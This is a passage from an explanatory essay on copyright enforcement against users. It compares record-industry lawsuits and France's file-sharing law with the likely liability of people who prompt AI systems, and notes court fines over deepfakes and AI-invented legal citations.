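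An AI provider under a strict liability rule could have a similar reason to refuse when in doubt, but the percentages do not apply to AI filters. A takedown notice comes from an outsider and concerns a file that already exists, so someone can later compare the file with the work. An AI service's own software blocks a request before there is any picture to compare. Users of the service have no statutory counter-notice, but they can rephrase the request or try another service. A person whose video was removed from YouTube cannot work around the removal as easily.

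### What happened when the record industry sued its customers

The largest campaign of lawsuits against users began in September 2003, when American record companies sued 261 people for sharing music online. By December 2008, when the companies announced they were ending the campaign, they had sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, one of the few who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for sharing 24 songs.

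The threat seemed to work at first. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Some of that drop may have come from people who kept downloading but no longer admitted it to an interviewer. By February 2004 the share had risen to 18%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by tracking what more than 2,000 people actually shared on a file-sharing network. The record companies had said they would target people who shared large numbers of songs, and those people cut back the most. Yet plenty of music remained available, because a song stays on the network as long as a few people share it.

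France tried warnings, as Cox did, but established them through a 2009 statute. A public agency wrote to people whose connections had been used for file-sharing and could refer them for prosecution after a third detection. Courts could impose fines and, until 2013, suspend a person's internet access.

Danaher and colleagues (2014) compared French sales on Apple's iTunes store with sales in five other European countries. Song sales rose 22.5% more in France than the comparison predicted, and album sales rose 25% more. The rise began when the French public became aware of the law, well before the agency sent its first warning. This suggests that publicity deterred people, although anything else that raised iTunes sales only in France would look the same in the data.

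By contrast, Arnold and colleagues (2014) surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found that the law neither deterred people from piracy nor reduced how much they pirated, and that some who understood it well moved to channels the agency did not monitor. Both studies could be right if the law persuaded some casual users to buy more music while committed ones found other sources.

Copyright owners would have more trouble finding AI users to sue than they had finding file sharers. File-sharing networks revealed users' internet addresses to anyone who joined, but chatbot requests are private, so copyright owners would mostly catch people who publish the output. People who fear detection could also switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, much as some French file sharers moved to unmonitored channels.

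### Cases against AI users

The AI copyright suits described in earlier sections are all against companies. As of March 2026, courts had not ruled directly on whether a person who prompts an AI system is liable for an infringing output, according to National Law Review. The nearest case involving a business customer is the 2024 Guangzhou ruling against the website that offered Ultraman pictures from another company's model, but that website was a deployer with its own users.

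Outside copyright, courts have held users liable. In September 2025, Australia's Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 (about US$225,000) for posting deepfake pornography of prominent women. The case against him was straightforward because he had published the images and the law specifically prohibited doing so. The court therefore did not need to divide responsibility between him and whoever made the software.

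Courts have also fined lawyers for filing AI-written briefs with invented citations. In July 2025 a federal judge in Colorado fined two lawyers $3,000 each over a brief with nearly 30 defective citations. These fines enforce a lawyer's own duty to check what they file, which is the same whichever company's chatbot made the mistake. Fines have not ended the problem, since the Colorado case came two years after a widely reported $5,000 fine in New York. But lawyers' use of AI has grown so much since then that the rate of such mistakes may still have fallen.

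National Law Review advises businesses to compare AI outputs with existing works before publishing them, avoid prompts that refer to a specific protected work, and keep records of their prompts. Those records could help Shane show that he asked only for a love song, but they could also be used against a T-shirt seller who typed "Darth Vader". No study appears to have measured how many businesses follow this advice, or whether businesses check outputs less carefully when their provider indemnifies them.
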